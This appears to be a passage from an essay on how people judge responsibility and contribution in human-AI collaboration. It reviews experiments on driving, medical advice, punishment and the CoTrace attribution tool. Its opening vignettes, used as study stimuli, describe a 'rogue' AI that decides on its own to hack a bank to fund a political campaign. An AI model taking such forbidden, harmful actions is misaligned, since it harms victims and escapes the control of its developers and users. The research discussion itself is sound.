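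In the other story, the AI chooses by itself to hack the bank, and the developer has skipped adequate security tests. The developer's responsibility rating was 82 and the AI's was 73. The user's rating dropped from 51 to 38, even though in this version he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly, so including the developer reduced only the user's responsibility.

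These are all versions of one strange crime story. In the version where Brown follows orders, the AI is "rogue" and wants to fund its own political campaign. People's judgments might well be different for a doctor who follows ordinary medical advice.

### Sharing the wheel

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared a car and arrived late. The AI knew where the traffic was and the human knew which roads were closed. Partway through, the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided.

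Their model of the human's responsibility is

r = α₁ + α₂E + α₃C + α₄EC.

E is how likely she was to make the other decision, given what she knew, and C is the probability that the other decision would have got them there on time. The model multiplies E by C, so a missed chance counts for more if she could have been expected to take it. For the AI, the model uses the chance of success without any help from the AI (the human-alone baseline) and adds a term that rises as the human's responsibility falls.

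The commutes came in pairs that looked the same except for the state of one traffic spot, which determined whether the other decision would have worked. Participants held the human 6.5 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other decision would have worked. The effect is modest and uncertain, with an interval from −0.75 to 13.8.

Across the 16 trips, the counterfactual model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that counted only how long she had driven. For the AI, the simpler model did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the counterfactual model. But the ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip, and the counterfactual model changes one decision for the human but removes the AI altogether. The results therefore don't clearly show that people judge humans by what they could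 have done and machines by what they did.

People also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted six models to each participant's judgments of the human's responsibility, time at the wheel was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full model was best for only three.

### Judging someone who took advice

People seem to use something closer to the four baselines when they judge a doctor's conduct. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to imagine a lawsuit over a chemotherapy dose that harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

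| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 whatever the AI recommended. So participants compared the doctor with both the AI's recommendation and existing practice, and gave the AI's recommendation more weight. These comparisons set a standard of conduct, but they don't measure how many patients would have done better under either alternative.

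*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment that analysed answers from 1,202 Americans. The two effects ranked in the same order but were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. German doctors, whose colleagues advise the courts in such cases, rated accepting nonstandard advice about as reasonable as accepting standard advice.

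Punishment also depends on the advice someone received. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let 633 Americans spend up to 20 points of their own money to fine people who had kept a sum for themselves instead of sharing it with a charity. Participants spent 5.4 points on average if the person had received no advice, 4.3 if the advice had been to be selfish and 6.1 if it had been to share. Punishment did not detectably differ between AI and human advisers.

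This pattern fits the human-alone baseline fairly well. Someone who keeps the money after advice to share would almost certainly have kept it without advice, whereas someone who keeps it after selfish advice might otherwise have shared it, so part of the result may be due to the adviser. Leib and colleagues instead explain the pattern by how intentional the choice looks. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because resisting advice to share is evidence both that the person would have kept the money anyway and that they chose to keep it intentionally.

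### Tracing who introduced each idea

One could avoid imagined alternatives by recording who contributed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* presents a tool called CoTrace that does this for conversations between people and language models. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the conversation into small actions, such as asking, constraining or drafting, and identifies what the two parties are trying to produce. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
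2. It extracts the requirements for each goal, meaning conditions that the result either meets or fails, and records who created, revised or deleted them.
3. It looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. A direct connection scores 4 or 5 and an implicit one 1 to 3.
4. It adds up the scores for each party and role.

For party p, role ρ and requirement r, the last step is

M(p, ρ, r) = sum of I(a → r) over p's actions a in role ρ,

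where I is the influence score. If a traveller asks for a day in New York and the AI adds that the plan must include a rest after lunch, the AI gets the direct score for the rest and the traveller may get a smaller implicit score for having asked.

The first of three studies applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Humans did 75% to 89% of the goal shaping, and the models did nearly all of the execution. The models rarely set the overall aim, but their share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific, and they often supplied the detailed requirements.

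The second study used language models to play both the user and the assistant. The assistant normally created 31% of the requirements, but 70% when the simulated user was told to be vague. In a separate comparison, the assistant contributed directly to 43% of requirements when it had to send a message before each tool use, and to 25% when it could act silently. The number of requirements was essentially uncorrelated with the quality of the result.

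In the third study, ten people planned trips with an AI and then saw CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. They lowered their estimate of their own part in the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration, though the scores on the screen may have swayed them. Two graduate students also used CoTrace to review other students' work with an AI. They saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's assignment 0 and the other left the same assignment's mark at 100.

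### The baseline inside the trace

A record of who first stated each requirement needs no baseline unless it is used to measure contribution. Suppose a student introduced six of an essay's ten requirements and an AI introduced the other four. If each counts equally and neither party influenced the other's, the AI's share is 40%. But if the student was about to think of three of those four herself, the AI added only one requirement to what she would have had alone. Calling the AI's contribution 40% assumes that none of its four ideas would have come up without it.

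The assumption is probably least accurate for writing and planning, where the models' requirements largely resembled the users' own. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* describes them as types that "users could also have introduced". In programming and data analysis, some kinds of requirement came almost entirely from the models, so the trace may be closer to the human-alone baseline.

The third step also relies on an unstated counterfactual. CoTrace's instructions define an implicit connection as context that "influences, motivates, or triggers" a requirement. If a user sees a draft and then asks for a shorter one, the draft triggered the request only if she would not have made it without seeing the draft. The language model can only infer this from the text, and nobody has specified what she would have seen instead.

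Researchers could test such guesses in the simulated conversations by deleting the AI's proposal and rerunning the simulated user from that point. If the same requirement appears in seven of ten reruns, the AI's proposal raised its chance by only 30 percentage points. This would measure what the simulator does, which may not be what a real student would have thought of.

Tracing can also miss part of the operator's work. One participant in the trip-planning study objected that CoTrace "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items" the AI had offered. CoTrace's instructions include choosing an option as a form of influence, but a choice that leaves few words in the log is easy to undercount. That would be a serious omission for an operator whose whole job is to accept or reject recommendations.

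### Mistakes or answers to another question

Some of the departures from counterfactual comparison are sensible. In the story with the negligent developer, participants thought the bank might well have lost the money without the user, but he still ordered the theft. A thief doesn't stop being a cause because another thief was waiting. Tracing has the same advantage when either party would have succeeded alone, because a record shows whose idea they actually used. (The formal degrees of responsibility described earlier were partly designed for such cases.)

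Brown's high rating is also defensible as a judgement about blame, since he could have refused, but it is less convincing as a judgement about causation. Participants' blame ratings, 87 for Brown and 57 for the AI, were almost the same as their causation ratings, so they may have treated the two questions as one. A hospital that used such judgements to improve its results could blame doctors for following bad advice while keeping the AI that gave it.

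The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 when Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This drop looks more like a mistake, because the user had given the same vague instruction and the AI had again chosen to hack the bank. The extra detail may have drawn attention away from him, but it was no reason to think he had contributed less.

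*Who Shaped What?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people judge contributions to creative work by the amount of human or AI activity, but also by originality, effort and control. Someone who wants to know whether a designer has talent may reasonably care about these things even if the AI would have produced an equally good picture without her.

Responsibility can also depend on what a person does with an idea after receiving it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* discusses academic reviewers who take a criticism of a paper from an AI. One reviewer checks the criticism, agrees with it and can defend it, while another submits it without being able to explain it. The AI supplied the criticism in both cases, and the paper may receive the same verdict, but only the first reviewer has made the judgement her own. If she checked it away from the screen, the records of the two conversations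 could look identical.
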